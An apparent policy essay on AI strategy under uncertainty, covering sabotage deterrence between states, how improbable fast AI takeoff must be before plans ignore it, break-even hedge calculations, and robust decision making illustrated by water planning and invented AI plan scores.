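Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reject an unrestrained race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They too think superintelligence could let one state dominate the others. Their answer, which Perry World House summarises, is "mutually-assured AI malfunction", in which each great power deters the others from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. This could range from cyberattacks on training runs to physical attacks on data centres.

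A threat of sabotage is credible only if the weaker side would rather attack than wait. Pruet and colleagues consider two countries, one permanently behind in AI. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker country loses by attacking and can tolerate the result of waiting. If AI suddenly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the weaker country has a much stronger reason to strike first. Threatened sabotage therefore deters best if advantages arrive abruptly, which is also when a mistake about timing would be most dangerous. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make major discoveries inside a data centre with little for outsiders to observe, in which case a rival might strike years too early or a month too late.

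Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold and want governments to protect it. They recommend that the United States check its nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, bring AI experts into nuclear policy, and keep channels open to other nuclear powers. These measures would be useful even if dominance turned out to be possible. They also want governments to watch for rapid gains in a rival's AI, which would be a signpost that their main assumption was failing. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to spread capable AI widely is riskier if dominance is possible. Open release might keep rivals close to the leader, but it would also give a hostile state more AI capability to build on.

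Even if no country can gain a decisive strategic advantage, a government might act on the false belief that its rival will soon have one. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect that such a government might build more warheads, cut the number of steps needed to launch them, or let the crews of mobile launchers decide for themselves when to fire. Each of these makes accidental nuclear war more likely, especially between countries with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan. Pimpale adds that governments might attack one another's AI and chip industries, possibly long before anyone had built the weapons they feared. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise treats both technological progress and beliefs about it as influences on the nuclear risks that countries are willing to take.

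The claim that no one will gain a decisive strategic advantage can therefore be true and still be unsafe to plan on. A plan that relies on it works only if every nuclear power also believes it, or at least doesn't act on the opposite belief. That condition is harder to defend, because influential people, including Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, already argue in public that dominance is possible. However, planners can influence beliefs. Winter-Levy and Lalwani advise American officials to be careful about claiming that the country must win an AI race or be the first to build a decisive weapon, since rivals may believe them.

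## How improbable a scenario must be before a plan can ignore it

The evidence on jumps, takeoff speed and decisive advantage leaves each of these scenarios with some probability. A plan can ignore a scenario if its residual probability is below its break-even probability. The residual probability is how likely the scenario remains after accounting for the arguments against it and the chance that those arguments are flawed. The break-even probability is the level above which the scenario is worth preparing for.

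### The chance that the argument is flawed

Suppose a safety report concludes that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance of happening. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would then have a one in a thousand chance, the real probability is just over one in a million. The general formula for a scenario S is:

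P(S) = P(S | sound) × P(sound) + P(S | flawed) × P(flawed)

An argument against a fast takeoff might, if sound, leave it only a 0.1% chance. If the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and a fast takeoff would have a 20% chance in that case, the overall probability of a fast takeoff is 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 2.1%. Nearly all of this comes from the possible flaw. Strengthening the argument's conclusion from "very unlikely" to "impossible" would only lower the probability to 2%. Halving the chance of a flaw would lower it to 1.1%, so checking the argument for mistakes is more useful than strengthening its conclusion.

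Flaws are common even where people try hard to avoid them. Ord and colleagues report that roughly 1–2% of drug doses given in hospitals are wrong, about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, and audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88%. Journals retract very few papers, but one statistical estimate is that they would retract 0.1–1% if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

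A calculation with correct arithmetic can still be wrong if the model omits something important. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The underlying theory can also be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from within.

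Physicists made a similar mistake about the safety of a particle collider. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, they calculated that its chance of producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. Five years after the collider opened, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The physicists had treated the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, but any observer must live on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the physicists' conclusion was right even though their argument was flawed.

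Arguments about AI takeoff involve less arithmetic than these but rely on much weaker theory, so a 10% chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Of the events that Tetlock's experts considered almost impossible, 15% happened.

It is harder to say how likely the scenario would be if the argument failed. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests moving back towards one's estimate from before hearing the argument. If an election model gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning but turns out to be broken, the estimate should move back towards 50%. A lottery with a billion players needs no such correction, because one in a billion was already the sensible starting point. For a takeoff of less than a year, Davidson's estimates of 10% and 25% are a reasonable place to start.

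When an argument puts the probability of a scenario as low as 0.1%, there is far more room for error above that figure than below it, although a flaw in the argument could also mean the risk is lower. Correcting for possible flaws matters much less when the argument puts the probability at 10%.

A second argument can greatly reduce the residual if it would fail for different reasons. If two arguments each have an independent 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%, and the 2.1% in the example falls to about 0.3%. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider used two arguments in this way. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate at once, and that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, cosmic rays would already have made enough of them to destroy dense stars that astronomers can still see. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain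 Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of these physicists spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than the chance of error in any chain of human reasoning.

The arguments against a takeoff within days are less independent than they look, because the discovery of a much better way for AI to learn could defeat several of them at once.

Outside reviewers can also look for flaws. Anthropic argued in an August 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models was low. METR accepts that conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. What reviewers can find depends on what the company shows them. METR had extensive non-public data, whereas Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the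 report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

### The probability at which a hedge pays

Suppose a hedge costs C and would remove a share e of the loss L if scenario S happened. If S has probability p, the expected benefit is p × e × L, so the hedge is worthwhile when p is greater than C/(e × L).

A government might spend $2 billion on the power and staff to suspend AI development within a day. Suppose this hedge would prevent a fifth of the damage from a fast takeoff. If the damage would be $100 billion, the hedge breaks even at a probability of 2/(0.2 × 100), or 10%, so the government can ignore a scenario with a residual probability of 2.1%. If the damage would be $1,000 billion, the hedge breaks even at 1%, and the government should pay for it. A planner who used the argument's own figure of 0.1% would ignore the scenario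 in both cases.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) proposes that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is consistent with the formula, in which a larger L lowers the threshold. But the threshold also depends on the hedge's cost and effectiveness, which Price's rule leaves out.

Hedges can also do harm. The government might suspend a company's work because of a false alarm, and delay useful medicines. If the hedge does an average harm H when S does not happen, it pays only if:

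peL > C + (1 − p)H

Equivalently, p must exceed (C + H)/(eL + H). The table applies this formula to a hedge that costs $2 billion, with losses and harms also in billions of dollars.

| Loss (L) | Share removed (e) | Harm if S does not happen (H) | Break-even probability | Worth it at 2.1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 0 | 10% | No |
| 1,000 | 20% | 0 | 1% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 20% | 5 | 3.4% | No |
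| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 200% | No, nor at any probability |

Even if S were certain, the hedge in the last row would prevent only $1 billion of damage, which is less than it costs. If e is near zero for every available hedge, the plan can ignore the scenario however probable it is. But e measures how well a particular hedge works, so before dropping the scenario, planners should consider more than the first hedge they thought of, including research that might produce a better one.

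These examples use a residual probability of 2.1%, but the published arguments do not justify a figure below about 10% for a takeoff within months. A government in the situation described in the second or third row would have to prepare for such a takeoff.

The economist Charles Jones makes a similar calculation for human extinction in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's national output would remove a quarter of it. He values an American life at $10 million, as US agencies commonly do, and gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output each year on reducing the risk.

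That result depends heavily on the assumptions. The best amount to spend is zero if the risk is 0.1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective. By Jones's approximation, the break-even risk is about 0.33% in the main case and 1.7% with the less effective spending. He also ran 10 million simulations with risk, effectiveness and other values drawn from wide ranges, and the best amount was zero in a third of them. In slides on the same work, Jones describes such cases as "Little risk, or not much can be done". The share of the risk that spending could remove is a guess, and it affects the answer as much as the size of the risk does.

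### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on such estimates. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of similar drivers, but no past event closely resembles human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with counts of smaller impacts, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

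Only personal judgement is left for estimating these probabilities, and it varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

A forecaster's track record does not show whether to trust their very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a second one who differs only in never giving any event less than 1%. With a standard scoring method, telling them apart reliably would take around a hundred million forecasts. They also point out that no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, so any allowance for flawed arguments has to be a guess. Ord and colleagues agree that this chance cannot be estimated accurately, but they think crude estimates are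 enough to show that nobody should take a figure like one in a billion at face value.

Price replies that decisions have to use rough probabilities whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. Before the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, NASA's engineers had too few shuttle launches to calculate a reliable failure rate, but they still put the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about one in 100. Managers aimed for one in 100,000. The shuttle programme lost two crews in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was much more accurate. However, a shuttle is far more familiar than a superintelligence, and its engineers had built the parts they were worried about.

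A planner only has to know which side of the threshold the probability is on. If a hedge breaks even at a probability of 1%, people who believe 3% and people who believe 30% should both pay for it. Jones's threshold of 0.33% is a harder case. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' median comes to about 0.05% a decade, below the threshold, and the experts' to about 0.4%, just above it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore a strong argument against using these estimates to justify a vast spending programme, but a much weaker one against a cheap precaution that would be worth its cost on almost any serious estimate. When the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, planners need a method of choosing that does not depend on trusting any of them.

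Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". This is a good test for finding policies that nearly everyone can support, but it is too strict to be the only one. If the risk is negligible, a hedge that has any downside fails the test unless it also has some other use, so a household that followed this rule would never buy fire insurance.

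They also believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If so, e is negative, and no probability of catastrophe could justify the restrictions. But a reader of their essay replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Someone who thinks AI's future is too uncertain to forecast needs a good reason to be confident about how restrictions would affect it.

Other sceptics treat uncertainty as a reason for calm. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, that existential risk is only one distant possibility among many, and that society should therefore press ahead. Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He argues that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching, nobody would know what would happen, but that would be no reason to expect safety.

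Base rates don't fix Cowen's argument, because they depend on which past cases AI is compared to. None of around a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species replaced its ancestors, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons takes as much argument as the original question. Listing a hundred possible outcomes doesn't give each of them a 1% chance either, since some are far more likely than others.

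Alexander goes too far in the other direction when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. The aliens might come to kill us, trade with us or study us, and those three possibilities cannot each have a 50% chance. Ignorance alone does not justify giving disaster either a high or a low probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not commit the fallacy Alexander describes. They largely agree with him that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and object only to governments basing policy on probabilities that are so poorly supported.

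### When the stakes are enormous

As L grows, the break-even probability shrinks towards zero. Critics worry that anyone could then justify any hedge by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomical reward that is extremely unlikely to be real.

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2025) builds on the work of Ord and colleagues to argue that being 99% sure that little is at stake should not reassure anyone, because the other 1% can outweigh everything else if its stakes are extremely high. He makes an exception where an opposite possibility of similar size cancels out those stakes. He also dismisses "Pascal's muggers", who promise or threaten enormous stakes to get someone's money, by giving their claims a vanishingly small probability.

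In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, David Thorstad (2025) objects that people who argue like this often assume the 1% without supporting it. Anyone can invent a scenario with huge stakes, such as a future dictator who tortures everyone for a very long time, and most such scenarios deserve probabilities far below 1%. A claim that combines several bold assumptions can be even less probable.

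Thorstad is right that high stakes are no substitute for evidence about p. But he mainly criticizes claims about the very distant future, such as the claim that the risk of extinction will soon fall sharply and stay low for a million years. Planners deciding whether to rule out a fast takeoff have growth models, data and expert forecasts to consult, and many estimates of its probability are above 5%. The stakes don't have to be astronomical either, since the hedge with a 1% threshold needed a loss only 500 times the cost of the hedge.

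People also commonly act on much smaller probabilities. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, gives the examples of voting in large elections and looking for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion per year for large asteroid impacts, and governments still spend a good deal of money assessing the risk.

Ord and colleagues also consider whether their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. A hedge against a fast takeoff, by contrast, needs a known way of reducing the damage by more than it adds elsewhere.

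This matters most for drastic hedges, because their harms can grow with the stakes. A worldwide halt to AI development, for instance, might lead to a war or a lasting tyranny. Suppose a hedge would remove 20% of the loss if S happened, but would do an average harm equal to 10% of that loss if S did not happen. Even if the hedge were free, the break-even probability of S would be 0.1/(0.2 + 0.1), or 33%, however large the loss was.

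### Who carries the burden of proof

Price thinks the burden of proof falls on people who want to set aside a catastrophic risk, because wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it. Criminal courts similarly demand more of the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think people who use high estimates of risk to call for limits on freedom have to justify those estimates.

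Both positions start from the consequences of being wrong, which the break-even formula already includes through L, C and H. Adding a special burden of proof after setting the threshold would count those consequences twice. The burden should instead vary with the action. Anyone who wants to leave out the $2 billion emergency power, which has a 1% threshold, needs good grounds for putting the scenario's probability below 1%. Supporters of a worldwide halt, which would cost far more and could do great harm, have to show that the probability is above a much higher threshold.

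People can still disagree about which probability to start from. Thorstad wants extensive argument before giving a bold claim more than a trivial probability. In a comment on his essay, Chappell calls this "stacking the deck", because they disagree about which claims are bold. Chappell finds it just as implausible to be nearly certain about the limits of technology centuries from now. Neither can settle the disagreement by declaring his own starting point the default. A planner can still check whether it affects the decision, since both starting probabilities may fall on the same side of break-even.

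The formula leaves out another of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons, which is that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, even if acting on those beliefs would have good results on average. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. An AI company could therefore delay its own release because of a 5% estimate that it cannot fully explain, but a government that wanted to ban everyone's open models would need to give the public a better argument.

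## Comparing plans when the probabilities are not trusted

Davidson's estimates of 10% and 25% for a takeoff of less than a year would fall on either side of a 20% break-even point, and more argument may not settle which is right. Robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed around 2000, lets planners make progress without knowing which estimate is right.

Robust decision making grew out of a dispute at RAND about the use of combat simulations. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the colleagues who built the simulations to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined because they thought their models gave insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered what insight a model could give if nobody trusted its predictions. With robust decision making, analysts can still use such a model to learn which assumptions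 a plan depends on, by running it many times with different assumptions.

### How the method works

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a cycle of four steps. One of its examples is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California that wrote a 25-year plan in 2005 without considering climate change.

1. **Frame the decision.** The people involved agree on their goals, the options, the uncertain factors, and a model that connects actions to results. The water agency had six uncertain factors, including rainfall and the price of imported water. It counted its plan as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, came out at least 20% above the original best estimate.
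2. **Run each plan through many futures.** Each future is one combination of values for the uncertain factors. RAND ran the agency's plan through 200 of them, and it failed in about 120.
3. **Find the conditions under which the plan fails.** Analysts call this scenario discovery. A statistical program searches the results for a short description that covers most of the failures and few of the successes. The water plan was in trouble only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imports more than expected.
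4. **Revise and compare.** The planners look for changes that would remove the weakness and decide whether they are worth the trouble. Keeping the same plan but checking every five years for a growing gap between supply and demand, and correcting it, cut the failures to about 30. The agency also chose to expand water recycling and underground storage early, which left 25.

The agency could have removed nearly all the failures by adopting every improvement on the list at once, but that would have been much harder to carry out. The method doesn't determine how to weigh fewer failures against a harder plan. It also didn't require the agency's customers to agree about climate change, and Lempert and colleagues report that even some who doubted climate change supported the revised plan.

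### Asking what breaks the plan first

Analysts usually predict the future and then choose the best plan for it. They don't compare plans in the scenarios they ruled out at the start, so they don't learn how much their choice depended on ruling those scenarios out. Robust decision making reverses the order, so analysts first ask in which futures the plan fails and then whether they can rule those futures out.

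Lempert and colleagues give an example in which ruling out one scenario determined the answer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007, Congress had to decide whether to renew the scheme and wanted to know whether it saved taxpayers money. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that it would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners if the scheme ended and a large attack followed.

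RAND varied 17 uncertain factors over thousands of runs, and let the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay range from 0 to 100%. Only that share and the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses mattered much. At almost any share above zero, the scheme saved taxpayers money. The two agencies had in effect ruled out a bailout, which many people thought was unrealistic. Congress renewed the scheme, though it is hard to know how much the analysis influenced that decision.

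The same reversal can make a claim about AI more precise. Suppose a regulator needs six months to act on a warning, and AI software has to double in efficiency five times between the warning and the point of danger. At a recent pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, that takes about 22 months, so the regulator acts in time. The plan fails if doublings take less than 1.2 months on average, which is 3.75 times the recent pace. If danger is only three doublings away, the plan fails at 2.25 times that pace. Researchers can use measurements to argue about whether software progress will stay below 3.75 times its recent pace until the regulator has acted, whereas "there will be no fast takeoff" is too vague to check against the evidence on AI research. The number of doublings is a guess here, but the analysis shows that someone needs to estimate it.

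### The Colorado River

The largest recent application is probably on the Colorado River, which supplies about 40 million people. The operating rules for its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) uses methods for deep uncertainty to compare possible replacement rules. The bureau began using these methods in a 2012 study with RAND.

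The Bureau of Reclamation first tried to improve its predictions. In 2004 it began investing in better long-range forecasts of the river's flow, but they improved only slightly. Researchers expect the basin to become drier, but the bureau found no scientific consensus on how likely any given flow is. It also says that its earlier reliance on probabilities left the reservoirs with too little protection against a drought that began in 2000.

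So the bureau ran each plan through 400 possible futures for the river. As its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains, it asked how widely each plan met its goals and what flows would make it fail. Below 3,490 feet, the dam at Lake Powell can't generate electricity and may not reliably release enough water downstream, so one goal was to keep the lake above 3,500 feet. The corresponding level for Lake Mead was 975 feet. In the table, the first two columns of figures cover 2027 to 2039. The last gives the average flow over 2027 to 2036, in millions of acre-feet a year, at or below which Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet at least once. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land with a foot of water.)

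| Plan | Futures in which Powell stays above 3,500 ft | Futures in which Mead stays above 975 ft | Flow that breaks the plan at Powell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 4% | 32% | 19.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 19% | 62% | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven (two versions) | 35% | 69% or 81% | 12.5 |
| Preferred | 58% | 72% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 81% | 74% | 9.3 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 94% | 77% | 8.1 |

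The bureau preferred a plan that protects Lake Powell in 58% of the futures to one that protects it in 94%. The more protective plans release less water from the lake and, on average, impose larger cuts on users downstream. The bureau considered its preferred plan a better balance. In August 2026 the Interior Department (2026) adopted that plan as a ten-year framework, with detailed rules for the first two years.

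The bureau first found the flow at which each plan fails, and only then considered whether it could rule that flow out. The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million acre-feet, so the first three plans in the table would fail at flows the river has already had. The preferred plan fails at 10.1 million acre-feet, about 15% drier than that record, and the bureau calls such a failure "reasonably unlikely" by 2036.

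This exclusion relies on a base rate that is changing. The bureau's estimates suggest that 2017 to 2026 will average about 11.5 and become the new driest decade. The bureau admits that the decline could continue, and nobody will know for years whether the plan works. But readers can see exactly what the plan assumes and how large the margin is, which they could not have done if the bureau had left dry futures out from the start.

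The percentages in the table are shares of the 400 futures that the bureau chose to model, not probabilities. The 58% figure would be lower if the bureau had included more dry futures.

### An illustration with three AI plans

The scores below are invented to show how the comparison works. Plan A assumes gradual progress and relies on learning from each generation of AI. Plan B prepares for a fast takeoff, defined here as one that takes less than a year, but its restrictions would be wasteful if progress were gradual. Plan C begins like Plan A but adds some preparations for a fast takeoff and conditions that would trigger stronger measures. Each plan gets a score out of 100 for each of three futures. The number in brackets is the plan's regret, which is how many points it scores below the best plan for that future.

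| Plan | Gradual progress | Fast takeoff | Jump | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (built for gradual progress) | 90 (0) | 10 (50) | 5 (25) | 50 |
| B (built for a fast takeoff) | 55 (35) | 60 (0) | 30 (0) | 35 |
| C (mixed, with triggers) | 80 (10) | 50 (10) | 15 (15) | 15 |

Plan C is not the best plan in any of the three futures, but it is never more than 15 points behind the best one. It is the most robust plan by the rule of choosing the smallest maximum regret.

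A planner who dislikes that rule can ask what they would have to believe to prefer A. Set jumps aside for a moment, and let p be the probability of a fast takeoff. Plan A has the higher expected score if:

90(1 − p) + 10p > 80(1 − p) + 50p

This holds only if p is below 20%, so choosing A requires more than 80% confidence that there will be no fast takeoff. Critics can't refute A just by showing that a fast takeoff is possible, and supporters can't justify it just by showing that gradual progress is more likely than not.

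Davidson's estimates of 10% and 25% fall on either side of this threshold, so the better plan depends on which estimate is used. At 10%, A beats C by 5 points on average (82 to 77). At 25%, C beats A by 2.5 (72.5 to 70). A planner who can't decide between the two estimates gives up at most 5 points on average by choosing C, and scores 40 points more than with A if the takeoff happens.

Including jumps again weakens the case for A, because C also does better than A if a jump happens. If a jump has a 10% chance, A is better only when the chance of a fast takeoff is below 16%.

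Other rules give different answers. B has the best worst case, never scoring below 30. B and C tie on average regret at about 12, compared with 25 for A. A is not the best plan under any of these rules, so a planner who can't reliably estimate the probability of a fast takeoff should choose between B and C.

The result depends as much on the scores as on the rule. Plan C scores 50 in a fast takeoff only if its triggers work in time. If they come too late and C scores 20, its maximum regret rises to 40 and B becomes the most robust plan. Most of the hard questions about a mixed plan like C will probably be about its triggers.

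### Choosing the futures is also an exclusion

The table has only three futures, and all others have been ruled out without argument. If the analyst had listed only varieties of gradual progress, A would have had no regret and would have looked perfectly robust. Running a model a thousand times doesn't prevent this problem if none of the runs includes the event that matters.

The result is just as easy to tip the other way. Suppose someone adds a future with a takeoff within days, in which A scores 0, B scores 50 and C scores 5. C's maximum regret jumps from 15 to 45, and B becomes the most robust plan, with a maximum regret of 35. The evidence against a takeoff within days is fairly strong, but the rule gives that future as much influence as any other, so one improbable future can decide the comparison.

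Including a future in which AI progress stalls would make B look worse instead. If A scored 85 in that future, B 20 and C 70, B's maximum regret would rise to 65 and C's would stay at 15.

Extreme futures affect the ranking only when the plans perform differently in them. If every plan would score 0 in a takeoff within days, none of them has any regret there, and the ranking stays the same. The planners should still note that none of their plans works in that future.

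The climate study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) deals with a similar choice. Its researchers choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret across 100 possible states of the world, and also try the smallest average regret. Averaging reduces the influence of a single extreme future, but it gives every future on the list the same weight. In a table of four futures that includes a takeoff within days, that takeoff gets a weight of one quarter.

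Planners therefore still have to ask how likely the extreme futures are, but they can ask later and about fewer futures. A future's probability matters only if adding that future changes the choice of plan. When it does, the planners should report the result with and without that future, and use the residual probability to decide whether to include it.

### Is it rational to seek acceptable results in many futures?

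Supporters of robust decision making often recommend "robust satisficing", choosing a plan that gives acceptable results across a wide range of futures rather than the best result in the most likely one. In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether this rule is sound for decisions with very long-term effects.

Requiring a plan to be acceptable across a range could mean several things. "Acceptable" might mean a small regret, or a score above some fixed level. The range might consist of possible futures, or of the different probabilities that the evidence allows. If it consists of probabilities, a planner would check whether the plan's expected result is acceptable at a 5% chance of fast takeoff, at 10%, at 25%, and so on.

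The main argument for the rule is that the plan that is best on someone's best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude. Plan A is the best of the three if the chance of a fast takeoff is 10%, but at 50% its expected score is 50, compared with 65 for C. Mogensen and Thorstad find this argument intuitively persuasive, and they note that it also counts against rules that consider only the most pessimistic or most optimistic probabilities, since those rules ignore everything in between.

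They also defend the "acceptable" part by comparing probabilities to voters. Suppose 60% of voters prefer some mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer taxes alone. If the ballot offers two similar mixtures, the 60% may split evenly between them, and taxes alone will win with 40%. This can't easily happen if voters can approve every option they find acceptable. A rule that counts how often each plan comes first has the same weakness, because anyone can divide one policy into several slightly different versions.

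Measuring regret in the usual way, against the best available plan in each scenario, reintroduces the problem. Suppose the illustration also included a Plan D with scores of 20, 95 and 20, which is a bad plan overall, with a maximum regret of 70. Its 95 would become the best score in a fast takeoff, so C's maximum regret would rise from 15 to 45 while B's stayed at 35. B would then beat C, though neither plan's scores had changed. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold, especially for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it, but in that case every policy would have zero regret.

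That seems right for extinction and similar disasters. Regret is still useful for showing where a better plan exists, as long as planners check that adding or removing an option doesn't change their ranking.

Their most serious objection is that the rule may depend on hidden probabilities. To say that a plan succeeds in "more" futures, an analyst has to count them, and counting treats each as equally important. That looks very much like treating them as equally likely, which people adopted the method to avoid. The count also depends on an arbitrary choice about how to divide the futures. In the illustration, Plan A scores at least 50 in only one of the three futures, gradual progress. If the analyst split gradual progress into seven varieties, Plan A would score at least 50 in seven of nine.

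Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply for the version that uses a range of probabilities. If no single probability is correct, counting them doesn't amount to betting on which is correct. They aren't sure this will convince people, and they accept that it doesn't work when the items counted are futures, because exactly one future will happen.

The objection weakens the Colorado figures of 58% and 94% if readers treat them as more than a description of 400 model runs. It applies much less to scenario discovery. Finding that a plan fails if the river averages 10.1 million acre-feet or less requires a model of the reservoirs, but not a count of futures or an estimate of how likely that flow is. The objection doesn't undermine the 20% threshold in the illustration, for the same reason. Planners should probably give these failure conditions more weight than the success rates, even though the rates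 are easier to quote.

The rule also has two smaller problems, which are easier to answer. Because it accepts any satisfactory plan, it might permit one that is worse than another in every future, but planners can discard such plans first. Nobody can yet point to a record of good results from the rule, because the decisions it informs take decades to play out. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that people have to judge it by whether its reasoning is sound. They leave open whether another voting method, with no threshold, would be better.

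### How far anyone has done this for AI

Researchers in AI strategy have adopted the ideas of robust decision making more than its computational methods. For example, in RAND's own April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues recommend using forecasts to construct scenarios, much as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They separate policies that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as building technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems, from those that make sense only on certain timelines. Strict near-term safety requirements, for instance, make sense only if it arrives soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it doesn't.

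This sorting is sensible, but it is the judgement of people who have read the literature. Sarma and colleagues did not run the policies through a model to see where each one fails. They describe their work as a synthesis rather than original empirical research, and language models wrote most of the text under their direction. They also suggest that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that work well in easier ones. That may be true of testing laboratories, but less so of a plan like B, which gives up 35 points if progress is gradual.

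The review itself largely assumes that investment and progress will continue, and does not develop a scenario of lasting stagnation. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge this omission and call the conditions for another slump in AI research plausible. They left the scenario out to limit their scope, not because they think it too improbable to matter.

Other narrative work includes scenarios to 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries; RAND's crisis exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined emergency; and scenario planning by Convergence Analysis, an AI risk research group. Such work can expose futures that a plan has overlooked, but it covers only a few and can't show at what point between those futures the plan begins to fail.

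*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes that governments use robust decision making to choose what to prepare, since any broad set of AI scenarios will call for more than they can afford. This method would favour preparations that are valuable in many futures, along with cheap protection against the worst ones. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) likewise argues that governments can't depend on a single forecast of progress to 2030.

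Some of the necessary computation has been done. Tadepalli's simulations explore many ways that AI research could accelerate, but they don't test plans against them. Jones's 10 million simulations come closer, because they include a policy, the amount spent on reducing risk. But Jones calculated the best amount separately for each set of assumptions. A robustness analysis would instead take a few fixed amounts and look for the conditions under which each turns out badly.

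Jackson, Raman and Kryś (2026) find in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that rigorous quantitative methods for assessing AI's risks to society are still missing. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that scenarios without estimates of likelihood and harm can't support real trade-offs. But the illustration suggests that planners can postpone estimating likelihood, because the 20% threshold was a result of the comparison, not an input. They can't postpone estimating harm, because they need scores to compare the plans.

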